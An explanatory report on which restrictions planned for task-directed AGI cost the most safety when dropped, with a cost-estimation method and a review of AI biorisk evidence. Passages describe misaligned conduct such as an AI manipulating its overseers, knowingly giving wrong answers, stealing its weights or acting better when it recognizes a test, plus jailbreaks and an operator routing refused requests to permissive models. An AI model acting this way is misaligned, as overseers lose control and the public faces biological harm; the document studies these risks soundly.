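# Which dropped task-AGI restriction costs the most safety: how misuse and misalignment concerns rank them

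## The restrictions planned for task-directed AGI and what assistants do instead

Task-directed AGI, or task AGI, is a proposed kind of artificial general intelligence (an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) that would carry out human orders of limited scope and stop when each was done. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, developed the proposal in the mid-2010s, largely on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. He hoped to make a powerful system safer by leaving out skills its tasks did not need, detailed knowledge of human minds, and the habit of pushing every goal to its extreme. The training behind commercial assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini dropped all three restrictions. People who worry about AI seem to disagree about which loss reduces safety the most, roughly according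 to what they worry about.

### Orders with an end

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines a task as something the AI can finish with a bounded amount of work and resources. "Paint this car pink" is a task, but "make the world as pink as possible" is not, since more effort always brings more pink. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a system that takes orders of this kind a genie, as opposed to a sovereign, an AGI that pursues long-term goals in the world on its own judgment.

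A genie should be easier to build safely than a sovereign. It can ask its user questions before and during the job. It needs only enough power for the job, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself without limit. Its makers have to describe only what it means to do one job safely, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, while a sovereign's makers must describe everything that people value. The claimed gain is still modest. Arbital describes it as a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". A genie also creates more moral hazard, because its users face temptation for as long as they have it, whereas a sovereign mainly tempts its builders, before they switch it on.

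### Narrow capability, little human modeling, mild optimization

A system with narrow capability has only the knowledge and skills that its assigned tasks need. One that paints cars must know about paint and bodywork, but not virology. Yudkowsky's *Limited AGI* (last revised in February 2017) summarizes the idea as "don't run the search", since no filter is needed to catch a dangerous plan that the system never looks for. He also thought the restriction would be hard to build in. Extra ability helps with nearly any goal, so a capable planner will tend to acquire more of it, and designers would have to block that tendency throughout the system. A general intelligence also has no separate handcrafted modules for thinking about cars and planes that designers could size individually, because both abilities come from the same general machinery.

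Human modeling means representing what people believe, want, approve of or will do, in enough detail to predict them. Yudkowsky called a task AGI that does little of this a behaviorist genie. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes it as an AI that may model minds only through an approved class of simple models. The car painter could expect a pedestrian to keep walking and wait for her to pass, but it could not work out how to talk its programmer into letting it continue after he had decided to stop it. The restriction was meant to prevent this kind of manipulation, among other dangers. Arbital sketches two ways to build such a system. In one, the AI detects when a problem is about to turn into a problem about minds and hands it to the approved models. In the other, people design and limit all of the system's abilities so that it never becomes good at modeling minds. Either way the restriction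 is severe, because an AI that understands people poorly is also hard to teach what people want.

Mild optimization is pursuing a goal well enough and then stopping. The AI in Arbital's *Mild optimization* is asked to paint one car pink, and it does so without trying to improve "the twentieth decimal place of its car-painting score". A modest goal is not enough to make an agent stop, since the agent can always spend more effort on making sure that the car really is pink. The restriction was meant as a precaution, because any safety measure may contain a flaw, and a system that searches hard for the best-scoring plan is more likely to find one that exploits it.

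The three restrictions overlap, since Yudkowsky described mild optimization as a very general sort of limitation and the behaviorist genie as a limitation on one particular ability. To compare them, this report uses "narrow capability" to mean only a limit on knowledge and skills about the world, and treats mild optimization and the behaviorist genie as separate restrictions.

### The rest of the plan

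Task AGI was meant to have other limits too. A low-impact system prefers plans that change little besides what it was told to change. In an example from *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016), such a system fills a cauldron without building a self-replicating robot that goes on to flood the neighborhood. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes an AI that is made of algorithms people understand and does not substantially rewrite itself. Losing that limit could also, arguably, reduce safety the most. Finally, one careful project was meant to hold the system and use it for a "pivotal act", which Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines as an action that secures a win for humanity or makes one far more likely.

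MIRI (2017) joined these pieces together in a fundraising post that December, reasoning backwards from a good long-run future. It argued that humanity would need a stable period in which to think, and that somebody would first have to end the period of acute risk, most likely with some new technology. The most likely way to get that technology in time was for task-directed AGI systems to automate "a reasonably small set of concrete science and engineering tasks". A project attempting this would need a "minimal aligned AGI", MIRI's term for an aligned AGI with the fewest capabilities that suffice. It would also need tight secrecy, trustworthy leadership and enough of a lead over rivals to spend time on safety. MIRI did not believe that any such project existed.

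*Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explains that MIRI wanted developers of a "minimal aligned" AGI to do all the safety work they could and also keep capabilities to a minimum, because every added capability is one more thing to align and one more place to fail. Some readers had misread the phrase as "minimally aligned" and thought MIRI was recommending a weak system as a substitute for safety work. A good design should fail safely even if the system turns out much smarter than its builders intended, so developers were never meant to rely on weakness as the main defense.

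### How assistants came to be trained

Developers build an assistant in stages, and each stage departs from the plan in its own way.

The first is pretraining, in which a developer trains a neural network on a very large body of text, most of it written by people, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). OpenAI's GPT-3 showed in 2020 that one model trained this way could translate, answer questions and write simple code without being trained for each task. Pretraining removes the limit to narrow capability, because the text covers virology and network security as well as everyday subjects, and a network that predicts all of it well has to learn something about each. Human modeling probably begins here too, since it is easier to guess what a person will write next with some grasp of what that person believes and wants. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) says that pretraining builds broad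 knowledge of the world and later training shapes how the model uses it. Breadth has since come to define the product, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, describes "general-purpose AI" as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks.

The next step is training on human ratings, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a model tries different outputs, and training makes those that score well more likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe the steps of RLHF in *Misalignment or misuse?*. People compare the model's outputs and mark which they prefer. The developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict such preferences, and then trains the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues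 published the method in 2017, and OpenAI applied it to InstructGPT in early 2022 and to ChatGPT that November. In a later variant, constitutional AI, a language model supplies the feedback in place of people.

This reverses the behaviorist genie's design. The system is now trained to score well on a prediction of what people approve of, which Yudkowsky wanted to keep out of the system. The 2017 paper, which lists Christiano first, reflects a view he had already argued in his comments on Yudkowsky's list of open problems. He thought learning could handle nearly all of them. If a human rejected plans with huge side effects, for example, the agent would learn to avoid huge side effects. He also thought genies were impractical because they need a person for every consequential decision. A skeptical comment under Arbital's account of the behaviorist genie correctly predicted that nobody would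 accept such a massive loss of usefulness for the sake of safety.

RLHF already pushes a model towards a higher score, but human raters are slow and expensive. The push became much stronger when developers turned to tasks that a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. OpenAI's o1 made this kind of training widely known in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a description of its own version with its R1 model in January 2025. Developers then extended the training to long agent runs, in which the model works through many steps with tools, editing files or searching the web, and the reward depends on how the run ends. *MLExpert* (2026) reviews several methods, including one that uses the outcome of a whole run to train the decisions made along the way.

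By 2026 even a small model could go through the whole sequence. The recipe for *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) starts from a pretrained model and adds fine-tuning on worked examples, RLHF, reinforcement learning on reasoning and then reinforcement learning on agent tasks. In the last phase of fine-tuning, 68.9% of the text the model learned to produce was agent data and 8.7% was general instruction. Capability gains increasingly come from work done after pretraining, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a press account of the international report.

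The training stages have also begun to overlap. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), frontier models now go through a "midtraining" stage between pretraining and the later work. The paper's own recipe trains the model on hundreds of billions of tokens of code repositories, commit histories and build logs, with a small share of recorded agent runs. This raised one model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, from 60.7 to 64.5 after identical fine-tuning. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a similar stage that still uses next-token prediction, but on about 300 billion tokens of agent behavior generated by stronger models. So one cannot confidently assign each lost restriction to a single stage. *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a model's ability to plan over many steps is already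 present after pretraining or first appears later.

Mild optimization is the least clear-cut of the three departures. Yudkowsky was concerned with how hard the finished system searches when given a task, whereas reinforcement learning is a search the developer runs to produce the system. An assistant produced by intensive training may still write one email when asked for one, then stop. How much the pressure of training carries over into the assistant's behavior is an empirical question.

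### Two worries and two rankings

Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI's help. Misalignment is an AI's pursuit of ends that its developers and users did not intend. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which describes Google DeepMind's safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by who the adversary is. The adversary is the user when a hacker has an AI help him attack a power grid, and the AI when it gives its overseers confident answers that it knows to be wrong. They count a case as misalignment only if the AI in some broad sense knows that it is acting against the developer's intent. They class harm that the AI causes unknowingly as a mistake, which they expect ordinary testing to reduce. Some cases involve both misuse and misalignment, such as a misaligned AI that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights (the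 numbers that make up the trained model).

People who worry mainly about misuse tend to think that dropping the restriction to narrow capabilities reduces safety most, because a model cannot help with a weapon it knows nothing about. Those who worry mainly about misalignment point instead to dropping the limits on human modeling and strong optimization, because an AI with unintended goals becomes dangerous when it can manipulate its overseers and searches hard for ways to achieve those goals.

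Both rankings are inferred from each camp's arguments, because no published survey or paper appears to compare how much safety is lost by dropping each of the three restrictions. For misuse, the inference is fairly direct. Shah and colleagues consider misuse implausible if a model is simply unable to do harm, and they ask for safeguards only where testing finds the dangerous capability. For misalignment, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that a misaligned system with closed-ended goals ("have fun tonight" rather than "maximize pleasure") may be less inclined to seize power. This resembles the reasoning behind task AGI, though they add that nobody has yet confirmed it in complex environments.

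They also show that a departure from the planned restrictions that looks like a misalignment problem can add to misuse. Training on ratings makes a model more helpful and more honest, and therefore a better source of hazardous information for anyone who gets past its refusals.

The original plan fits the misuse ranking less well than one might expect. The behaviorist genie was to be ignorant of minds but superb at all material tasks, including inventing and deploying nanotechnology. In one example from Arbital's discussion of decisive tasks, such a genie builds a device that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. MIRI used "minimal" to mean the least capability needed to end a period of risk to the whole species, which is still a great deal. Such a system would not have been narrow in the sense that matters for misuse, because anyone who took control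 of it would also have had the nanotechnology. Protection against misuse was supposed to come from the project's secrecy and trustworthy command, which a company that sells an assistant to the public has also given up.

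## How to measure the safety cost of a dropped restriction

The safety cost of dropping a restriction is the extra harm to expect as a result. To estimate it, one compares today's assistant with the same assistant that still has that one restriction. If the restriction is narrow capability, the second assistant might know little about virology or network security but have the same training on human ratings and the same reinforcement learning. One then chooses a harm, such as an epidemic that somebody starts, and estimates its probability in a given year with each assistant in use. The gross cost is the difference between the two probabilities multiplied by the severity of the harm. The net cost is the gross cost minus the harm prevented by safeguards that partly replace the restriction, such as a misuse classifier, which is a second model that detects and blocks dangerous requests.

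*Gross cost = (probability with the restriction dropped − probability with it kept) × severity*

*Net cost = gross cost − harm that substitute safeguards prevent*

Severity can be measured in deaths or dollars, as long as the unit stays the same throughout. If dropping the restriction also makes the harm worse, each probability has to be multiplied by its own severity before subtracting. A restriction's total safety cost is the sum over all the harms it would have reduced, although harms that require dropping several restrictions at once are harder to divide among them.

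### Choosing what to compare with

People who model misuse already do a similar calculation. For each route of attack, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm of a success, then subtracts the same product for a world without AI. Separating these factors is useful because AI can draw in more attackers, help more of them succeed, or make each success worse. The paper also scales the result by how the developer releases the model. Access through a public interface counts as 1 and restricted access as less than 1. Weights that anyone can download may count as more than 1, since users can copy them, retrain them and strip out the safeguards.

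Quantitative models of AI risk usually take a world with little or no AI as their baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) defines the baseline this way, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines marginal risk as the risk added when every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI. This baseline is sensible for measuring how dangerous AI is, but wrong for ranking the restrictions. An assistant that knew nothing about network security could still write a fluent phishing email. If we compared against no AI, we would attribute that email to dropping the restriction to narrow capabilities, though a narrow assistant would have written it too.

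The comparison should be with a world in which all developers kept the restriction, because the ranking concerns what all of them did. If only one company kept its assistant narrow, an attacker would use a rival's, and that company's choice would seem to make almost no difference.

These measurements leave out the benefits of dropping a restriction. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) similarly assesses the added risk of releasing model weights but offers no way to weigh that risk against the benefits of release. An assistant that knows virology also helps people who develop vaccines, so a high safety cost does not show that dropping the restriction was a mistake.

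Expected harm suits misuse better than misalignment. People can count an attack's victims and losses, but there is no agreed unit for the harm done by an assistant that gradually steers its users' opinions. Anterola and colleagues use expected harm for cyberattacks and biological weapons. For AI that automates AI research, they measure the speed of AI progress instead, because no single route to harm covers that case. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover manipulation and loss of control as well, but have tested it mostly on cyberattacks. Narrow capability could therefore rank first partly because the harm from dropping it is the easiest to quantify.

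### A worked example: AI and epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict events, has published figures that fit the formula quite well. Its 2025 study, summarized in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 59% claimed expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work, and 78% had a doctorate. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME. Participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again assuming AI had reached a particular level of ability, and again with safeguards in place.

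The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. This rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, but fell to 0.4% if safeguards were added.

Because the 0.4% belongs with the 1.25%, the influenza scenario is the one that gives both costs:

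*Gross cost: 1.25% − 0.3% = 0.95 percentage points a year*

*Harm that safeguards prevent: 1.25% − 0.4% = 0.85 points*

*Net cost: 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.1 points*

Safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the gross cost. Because the epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, the gross cost is at least 950 expected deaths a year and the net cost is at least 100. Press accounts such as TIME's report the 1.5% and the 0.4% but omit the 1.25%, which makes the safeguards look slightly more effective than the experts judged. For the virology test alone, the gross cost is 1.2 percentage points.

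These figures only approximate the safety cost of dropping the narrow-capability restriction. The experts' 0.3% forecast for 2028 includes some chance that AI would already be helping attackers. If assistants were truly narrow, the risk might be lower and both costs higher, though probably not by much, since most of the experts did not expect the relevant abilities before 2030. The difference between two medians is also not the same as the median of the experts' individual estimates of that difference.

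The net cost depends on safeguards that AI developers only partly control. The experts assumed that developers would keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its refusals. They also assumed that the major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders, a safeguard outside the AI system. The law did not require this screening when TIME reported on the study. Homeland Security Newswire has since listed a report in *Science* on new US rules for ordering synthetic DNA. Until all of these safeguards are in force and working, the real cost is between the net and gross figures.

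DNA screening complicates the subtraction too, because it would also stop some attackers who had never used AI. If it lowered the baseline from 0.3% to 0.2%, the fair comparison would be between 0.4% and 0.2%, and the net safety cost would be 0.2 percentage points rather than 0.1. A safeguard should count as a substitute only for the harm the lost restriction would have prevented.

It is easier to estimate how much protections inside the AI system contribute to safety. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could do this. Testers try to get past the safeguards and record how much effort it takes. The developer then uses a model to estimate how many would-be attackers the extra effort would deter. Shah and colleagues also want developers to use AI to strengthen society's defenses, so that severe harm stays difficult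 even for people with AI help.

Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) gives a similar estimate. It covers attacks by one to five people and defines an epidemic as more than 10,000 deaths. Righetti estimates how many people could make a virus, how many would try, and how often an attack would spread. He then supposes that AI enables a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to make influenza and also helps with planning. The annual risk rises by 0.9 percentage points, from 0.15% to 1.05%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000 (90% range 1,200 to 305,000). He deliberately leaves out safeguards, so this is a gross cost. The agreement with the Institute's 0.95 points is weaker support than it looks, because the scenarios differ and Righetti drew partly on the Institute's survey. Anterola and colleagues considered the biological evidence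 too limited to set any numerical threshold.

### How each kind of evidence misleads

Incidents are the only evidence of harm that has happened, but many never reach the public record. Righetti counts about eight public cases involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some of the specialists he spoke to were confident that more than ten people a year intend such an attack, over thirty times the public figure. In cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate of about $500 billion in damage a year, while people reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. The larger figure is worldwide and includes spending on defense, so undercounting explains at most part of the gap.

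Harm counts also omit foiled attempts. Anthropic recently disclosed five cases of users who hid their country while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins, according to War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*. A death count would include none of them. Counting incidents can also overstate AI's contribution to harm, since an attacker who used a chatbot might have succeeded without it.

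Controlled trials deal with that last problem by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI. The difference in their results is the uplift, the increase in what people can do. But a trial usually covers only one step on the way to harm. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked forecasters to imagine a trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed at basic virus work. Their median estimate of the annual risk of a major outbreak rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%, presumably because an attacker must still intend harm, avoid arrest and choose a virus that spreads. Trials are also slow, so the models tested are often out of date by the time the results appear.

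Pre-release tests are quick enough to cover the newest models. Shah and colleagues propose giving a model tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, so that failure is evidence that it cannot do serious harm. A high score is harder to interpret. By April 2025 OpenAI's o3 matched the top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, yet a laboratory trial with models from that summer found no significant uplift for novices. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that many studies in this field were speculative or used weak methods, and called for a sound account of how AI would lead to harm and a robust way to test it. A model can also look safer than it is if it recognizes a test and behaves better than it would in ordinary use.

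Forecasts can cover the whole path from an AI's abilities to deaths, and they can include safeguards that do not exist yet. But forecasters of rare disasters get almost no feedback. Righetti points out how hard it is to tell a 1-in-100 risk from a 1-in-1,000 one without a long record. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the forecasts for a major outbreak ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. The forecasters' record on AI is also mixed. Most people in the Institute's 2025 study expected AI to match the virologists' test scores only after 2030, which was at least five years too late. In the later survey, the median forecaster expected 27% of novices with AI to complete the laboratory trial's core tasks, but only 5.2% did. After seeing the trial's results, the forecasters lowered their median forecast of outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%.

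### Mixing gross and net costs

Much of this evidence measures either gross cost or net cost, and the two are easy to confuse. Researchers often run tests and trials with safeguards off, as they did for some models in the laboratory trial, to find out what a model can do, so those results bear on gross cost. Incidents mostly happen with safeguards on, so they bear on net cost. Forecasts can be about either, depending on the question.

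Suppose, for illustration, that dropping the limit on human modeling had a gross cost of 0.5 points and, because few safeguards deal with it, a net cost of 0.4. In the Institute's figures for biological misuse, dropping the limit to narrow capability has a gross cost of 0.95 and a net cost of 0.1. Narrow capability would then rank first on gross cost, and human modeling would rank first on net cost. Both rankings are legitimate, because net cost measures the harm to expect while the safeguards hold and gross cost measures the harm people would face if the safeguards failed.

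It is an error to compare two restrictions using figures from different columns. Someone worried about misuse might compare virology tests run without safeguards with the manipulation seen in ordinary use, and conclude that narrow capability was by far the greater loss. Someone worried about misalignment might compare the small number of AI-assisted attacks with experiments in which a model acts without its usual oversight, and conclude the opposite. In the example above, the first comparison would be 0.95 to 0.4 and the second 0.1 to 0.5.

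### Reading too much into quiet years

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that no AI-enabled biological attack has happened, but a few years without one are weak evidence that the expected cost is low. If the annual risk of a major epidemic were 1.5%, the chance of getting through three years without one would be about 96%. At 0.3%, it would be about 99%. Those chances are almost equal, but the higher risk means at least 1,500 expected deaths a year, while the lower one could mean as few as 300.

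Murray and colleagues correctly say that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk, but the limit is loose. Ruling out an annual risk of 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level would take nearly 200 years without such an epidemic, assuming the risk stays the same while the models improve.

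## Narrow capability and biological misuse: what trials and incidents show

There is no AI-enabled epidemic to study, so people who think broad assistants make biological attacks more likely rely on an argument about who is able to carry one out. Trials can test part of this argument by measuring how much an assistant helps untrained people. Records of misuse provide evidence about another part by showing who asks for such help.

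### Will and skill

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets out the argument in full in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He starts from an older point by the computer scientist Bill Joy, that killing on a large scale takes both the will and the ability, and few people have had both. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose, and such people rarely want to kill strangers. A disturbed loner might want to, but he lacks the skill in biology.

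The exceptions Amodei mentions include Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, and Bruce Ivins, a biodefense researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks. He also mentions the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of these attacks used a contagious agent, which Amodei attributes to the difficulty of making or obtaining one.

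A general assistant could supply the missing skill. Amodei worries less about a model that recites facts than about one that guides an average person through a long process over weeks or months and helps when something goes wrong, as technical support does. The loner would then have a virologist's ability but lack the reasons a virologist has for restraint. Amodei does not expect attacks to begin as soon as they become possible, but he sees a serious risk of a major attack across millions of people and a few years.

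The link between will and skill matters, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100,000 people have the skill to start an epidemic, and one in ten million of them would want to. The expected number of people with both is 0.01. Now suppose AI gives the skill to another 100,000 people from the general public, of whom one in a million would want to. That adds 0.1, so the expected number of attackers rises elevenfold while the number of skilled people only doubles. If trained biologists were as likely to want an epidemic as everyone else, the expected number of attackers would also have doubled.

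Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed over 100 national security experts. 70% thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. They thought the main threat was that AI lowers the barrier for less-skilled people and states. But a survey of opinion cannot establish that AI assistants supply the missing skill, and skeptics have long doubted that they do.

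According to Amodei, skeptics said in 2023 that anyone could get the same information from Google as from a model. He replies that certain key steps and much practical know-how were never available there. Anthropic has added that web pages contradict one another and cannot help in real time when somebody gets stuck. Skeptics then raised a stronger objection, which can be tested in a laboratory, that models could explain the theory but could not get anyone through the whole process.

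### A laboratory trial with mid-2025 models

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude.) They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to use the internet with all known AI tools blocked.

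Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. Researchers use this virus to carry genes, and it is not known to cause disease. Nobody taught the participants any techniques or told them which materials to use, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether participants completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Its clearest lead was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner.

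With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 40.4% of the AI group and 18.8% of the internet group to complete the sequence. At the rates they saw, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

They therefore added an analysis they had not planned, pooling all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have made no difference or hurt a little, though the model gives an 85.5% probability that it helped. A threefold improvement is unlikely, because it lies above the top of the interval. For the three central tasks together,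 the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The AI group's advantage is clearer in a step-by-step record of progress. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after basic pipetting into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. The models helped people get started and get further, though few finished within eight weeks. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually, but the trial was too short to show this.

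Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it grew more confident that it would have helped them. Those who used the models most were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

The 1.42 figure is probably somewhat too high as a measure of the gross safety loss from dropping narrow capability, because the comparison group had no assistant rather than a narrow one.

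### What the transcripts changed

Some people took the result as confirmation that novices fail because they lack tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that comes from practice and is hard to put into words. If they are right, better models will not help much. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough yet.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked for the answer in participants' chats and laboratory notebooks. The analysis, a joint project of the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research organization RAND, appeared on November 6, 2026. It focuses on the DNA task, in which participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable method for joining them, a step that needs no laboratory skill.

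In the AI group, the success rate for the hands-on part was as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original data. Those data showed 56 people requesting the right pieces and 12 of them making the right product, but many of the 56 had also ordered wrong pieces. According to the notebooks, 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt. The original analysis had already counted four of them as wrong, so the other 23 came from the 56. Another four of the 56 used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 did.

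In the chats, the models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most, and that they handle badly written prompts much better.

The null result still holds for the models in the trial, but it now tells us less about newer ones. Novices' lack of hands-on practice would limit them whichever model they used, but developers can fix wrong advice, and to some extent already have.

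If all 60 people in the AI group who ordered materials had chosen correctly, and 41% of them had then assembled the DNA, about 25 would have finished that task instead of 12. Four of the actual 12 completed all three central tasks. At the same rate, about eight of the group's 77 members would have done so, or 11%, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. This estimate is rough. It could be too high, because people who chose the right materials may also have been more careful at the bench, or too low, because a better model would help with the other tasks too.

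So correcting this one fault would probably not have turned most novices into competent virologists. Rodriguez and colleagues compared the quality of the advice but did not watch anyone work with the newer models, so it would take another laboratory trial to learn how much more novices can do with them.

### Novices at a computer

A study published in the same month as the laboratory trial found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of difficult, computer-based biology tasks. ("Dual-use" knowledge can be used for both good and harm.) Ten participants, with backgrounds such as English or philosophy, alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47 knew some programming and did longer coding tasks, usually one each, either with AI or without it. Participants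 had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

People with AI answered correctly more than 17% of the time, against about 5% for people with only the internet. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). The ratio of the two accuracies is closer to 3.5. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. Expert virologists without AI scored 22.2%, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

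The difference in tasks is a likely reason why this effect is so much larger than the one in the laboratory. In the computer study, people only had to give a correct answer, while in the laboratory they also had to carry out the advice over several days without contaminating or killing their cells. Better models cannot explain the gap, because both studies used the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

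The questions also differed. Experts wrote those in the computer study, so a novice could give the model a precise problem in technical language. A novice at the bench first has to notice that something has gone wrong and then describe it, often without the right words. Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason why high test scores did not lead to laboratory success.

Much of AI's help with computer-based tasks may also have been in finding information. When Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper for one set of virology design tasks, the advantage of using AI disappeared (53.4% with AI, 58.2% without). This is weak evidence, because they had accidentally left out part of the instructions for that set and the models refused some requests.

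The reanalysis of the laboratory trial complicates the contrast between computer tasks and hands-on lab work, because choosing DNA pieces is a computer task and many people with AI got it wrong. In both studies, novices got less out of the models than the models could provide. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology knowledge, the best model scored 60.5% alone, while novices with access to several models scored 42.2%. That gap could narrow as people get used to working with AI, or as models do more of the work themselves.

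Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards hardly hindered them. However, this figure counts people who didn't mention difficulty in what they wrote, not harmful requests that got through. It also describes the safeguards of 2025, which developers have since strengthened.

### Who has asked for help

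In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five biology cases from real use. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic believes this is the first time a company has published evidence of possible misuse of its own platform for biological weapons.

| Research | Claude's part in it |
|---|---|
| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity, at a military institute | A classifier blocked the requests for help with a grant application, but Claude later helped to edit research write-ups |
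| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Two weaker models helped with planning, data analysis and writing |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
| A catalog of animal venoms and software to optimize them, with painkillers as a stated goal | Claude helped to build both, mostly without interference from the classifier |
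| Redesigning toxins by computer for a national research program | Claude helped with the work and with progress reports that the researcher asked it to keep vague |

These cases are a poor test of the argument about will and skill. The people in them were working scientists who already had the skill, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant any harm. The cases are more relevant to the danger that a general assistant speeds up experts, some of whom may unknowingly work for a state weapons program. Amodei raises that possibility only in passing, but it could matter a great deal. In Righetti's model of lone attackers, the damage is higher in scenarios where AI or other tools also help discover new viruses.

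How much Claude sped up the work is hard to judge. For the bird flu research, Anthropic describes the help as limited and mainly clerical. The classifiers had kept the researcher from using the stronger models, so they provided some of the protection that narrow capability would have. Writing a grant application in an hour is impressive, but it saves time on paperwork rather than on making a virus. The classifier allowed that application because its stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen it.

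The chikungunya case shows how a safeguard can fail when only one company has it. The request came through an unauthorized service that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The service's operator set it up to send other companies' more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. If every AI company had kept its assistant narrow, the operator could not have sent those requests to a more permissive model.

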